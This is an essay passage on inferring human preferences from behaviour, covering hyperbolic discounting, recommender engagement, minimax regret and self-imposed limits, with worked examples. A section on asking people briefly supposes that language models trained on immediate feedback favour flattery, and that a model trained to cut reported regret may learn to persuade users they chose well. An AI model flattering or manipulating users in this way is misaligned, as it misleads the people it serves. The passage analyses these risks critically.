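All of this assumes a constant discount factor, but people seem to discount hyperbolically. Skalse and Abate (2025), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, give the example of a hyperbolic discounter who considers joining a gym. Joining has a reward of −1, exercising a step later −16, and enjoying the benefits a step after that 30. If a reward $t$ steps away counts for $1/(1+t)$ of its value, joining and then exercising is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1 at the start. Once the person has joined, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1, so they would rather go home. A naive person joins and then goes home, a sophisticated person foresees this and never joins, and a resolute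 person joins and sticks to the plan.

Skalse and Abate prove that, for noisily rational versions of all three, behaviour isn't enough to work out what the person should do under a different kind of discounting. This holds in almost any environment, provided the two kinds of discounting give different weights to a reward one step away.

For example, suppose a second naive person at the gym enjoys being a member, with a reward of 1 for joining, −1 for exercising and nothing afterwards. They also join and then go home without exercising. The differences in value between their options are the same as the first person's at both decisions, so even their occasional lapses would look alike. Now suppose an assistant plans more patiently on each person's behalf, with a discount factor of 0.95. For the first person, exercising after joining is worth −16 + 0.95 × 30 = 12.5, so the assistant should urge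 them to exercise. For the second person, it is worth −1, so the assistant should leave them alone.

### Reading heavy use as strong preference

Recommender systems face this problem because they learn mainly from clicks and viewing time. Suppose someone on a video app goes on to the next video 90 per cent of the time. As with the rat that pressed nine times in ten, continuing seems to be worth 2.2 more than stopping, and a recommender might treat this as a strong preference for the videos. The user may love them, but may instead be putting off an unpleasant task or watching compulsively.

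The zero point matters here too, because the recommender can affect how long the session lasts. If it sets the reward for stopping to zero, each video looks like a gain of 2.2, so a longer session always looks better.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, argue that acting on an inferred reward can go wrong even when a platform's operators sincerely want to make its users better off. In their model, a user has an impulsive side and a deliberate side, and the platform observes only the resulting engagement.

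In a simplified version, suppose the first video is worth 3 to the deliberate side and each later one −1, so the deliberate side would stop after one. After each video, the impulsive side starts another with probability $p$, which adds $p/(1-p)$ videos on average. If $p$ is 0.5, the user watches two videos on average, and the session is worth 3 − 1 = 2. If the platform finds more tempting videos and $p$ rises to 0.9, the user watches ten on average, and the session is worth 3 − 9 = −6. Engagement has increased fivefold, but the session now harms the user.

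A user who foresaw that they would stay on an app on impulse for longer than they wanted wouldn't open it. How often people come back may therefore be better evidence of what they value than how long they stay, although this inference fails if they also open the app on impulse.

Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, compared engagement with what people say they want. They collected the posts that Twitter's engagement-based algorithm chose for each participant and the latest posts from the accounts that person followed, then asked the participant about both. The algorithm showed more emotionally charged posts and more hostility towards political opponents. Participants said these posts made them feel worse about the other side, and they didn't prefer the political posts the algorithm picked.

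That is good evidence that engagement and stated preference can differ, though mostly for political content. In an earlier report on the same experiment, Milli and colleagues found that participants generally preferred the algorithm's selection when they considered posts of all kinds. Ranking posts by stated preference instead would have reduced the anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

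Few users fill in surveys, so some researchers try to infer satisfaction from behaviour. Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *MTRec*, give the example of someone who clicks on a news story because of its headline and then feels uncomfortable reading it. They call the private feeling after each action a "mental reward", and estimate it from records of what people click on and skip, using inverse reinforcement learning. They then use the estimates as an extra signal to train an ordinary recommender.

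The inference assumes that users maximise their accumulated mental rewards. If that holds, a reader who dislikes a story will learn to avoid similar ones, and their later clicks will reveal the dislike. But a reader who feels worse after every angry story and still clicks on the next one will appear to enjoy them. The method would therefore fail for the users whose engagement is most misleading.

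Two details of the method add to the doubt. Zhao and colleagues keep the inferred rewards within bounds by penalising their squares. Many reward functions fit the same clicks, so this penalty helps determine where zero lies, even though it isn't evidence about anyone's feelings. They also estimate a range of possible mental rewards for each action, but in their model choices depend only on the average. A story that always gives a reward of 1 would therefore attract the same clicks as one that gives 11 or −9 with equal probability.

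When Zhao and colleagues tried the method on a commercial short-video platform for a week, average viewing time rose by 7 per cent. This shows that the mental rewards help to predict or increase viewing, but not that users were more satisfied, because longer viewing is the kind of behaviour they set out not to take at face value.

### Choosing cautiously

If several reward functions fit, a system can keep all of them and look for an action that does reasonably well under each. Suppose an assistant doesn't know which of the two naive gym members it is serving, and its options have these values:

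| Option | First member | Second member | Largest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insist on exercise | 12 | −12 | 12 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Send a gentle reminder | 8 | −1 | 4 |

The reminder is the safest option, although it isn't the best under either reward function. An assistant that arbitrarily picked one of the two functions and maximised it would therefore never send the reminder.

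*On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) shows formally that the best reward function to act on depends on what the system will use it for, and may not even be one that fits the evidence. Skalse and Abate recommend planning methods that allow for possible errors in the reward function.

The weakness of minimising worst-case regret is that the decision depends on which reward functions the system considers possible. Suppose it has to decide whether to put down a sick rat, and the rest of the rat's life could be worth anything between −100 and 100. Either decision could then leave the rat worse off by 100 than the alternative. If the range were −50 to 100, the cautious choice would be to let it live, and if it were −100 to 50, to put it down. Observed choices that leave the constant undetermined don't establish any of these ranges. If the system sets no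 limits, the possible regret is unlimited for both decisions, so this approach can't choose between them.

### Asking people

People can say things that their choices don't show, such as whether an hour on an app was good for them or only better than working. An honest answer can help locate the reward's zero point. But Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* that reinforcement learning from human feedback relies on people's immediate judgements. This works well for computer code but much less well for advice about relationships or difficult decisions, where people may like flattery best.

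One proposal is for developers to offer an optional mode trained on later outcomes, such as whether users regret a decision or have made progress towards their goals. Users would choose whether the model should carry out requests, think things through with them or challenge them. The model would have to justify any disagreement, and users could overrule the model.

Waiting to ask users whether they regret a choice makes their answers more relevant but harder to learn from. Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that delayed feedback is sparse and noisy, and many other things will have happened to the user in the meantime. Regret also involves a comparison with something that never happened, so someone who left a job on a model's advice can say how they feel now, but not how they would have felt had they stayed. If developers train a model to reduce reported regret, it may learn to persuade people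 that they chose well.

### Letting people limit their own choices

A choice about one's own future choices can reveal a conflict that ordinary choices hide. Suppose the gym offers a contract that forces members to exercise. Without it, joining isn't worthwhile for a sophisticated person with the first set of rewards, because they know they would go home. With it, joining is worth 1, so they would pay up to 1 for the contract. The person who only enjoys being a member would refuse the contract even if it were free, because it would reduce the value of joining from 1 to 0.5.

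*Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2022) reports a randomised experiment in which letting people set limits on their future screen time substantially reduced their use. A recommender could treat such a limit as evidence that a person spends more time on an app than they want to.

The absence of a limit is much weaker evidence. A naive person with the first set of rewards expects to exercise anyway, so they wouldn't pay for the contract, although they need it most. Allcott and colleagues also found signs that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems.

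Even when someone sets a limit, it isn't obvious how much weight the system should give it. A limit of 30 minutes a day suggests that the person, when planning, prefers 30 minutes to two hours, but even the 30 minutes might be unpleasant. If the same person removes the limit at midnight, the two choices conflict. Removing it may have been a lapse, or the limit may have been too strict, perhaps because the person felt guilty when setting it or didn't foresee that a friend would call. To decide which choice to follow, the system needs an assumption about when people judge their own interests best, and a record of limits set and removed doesn't provide one.
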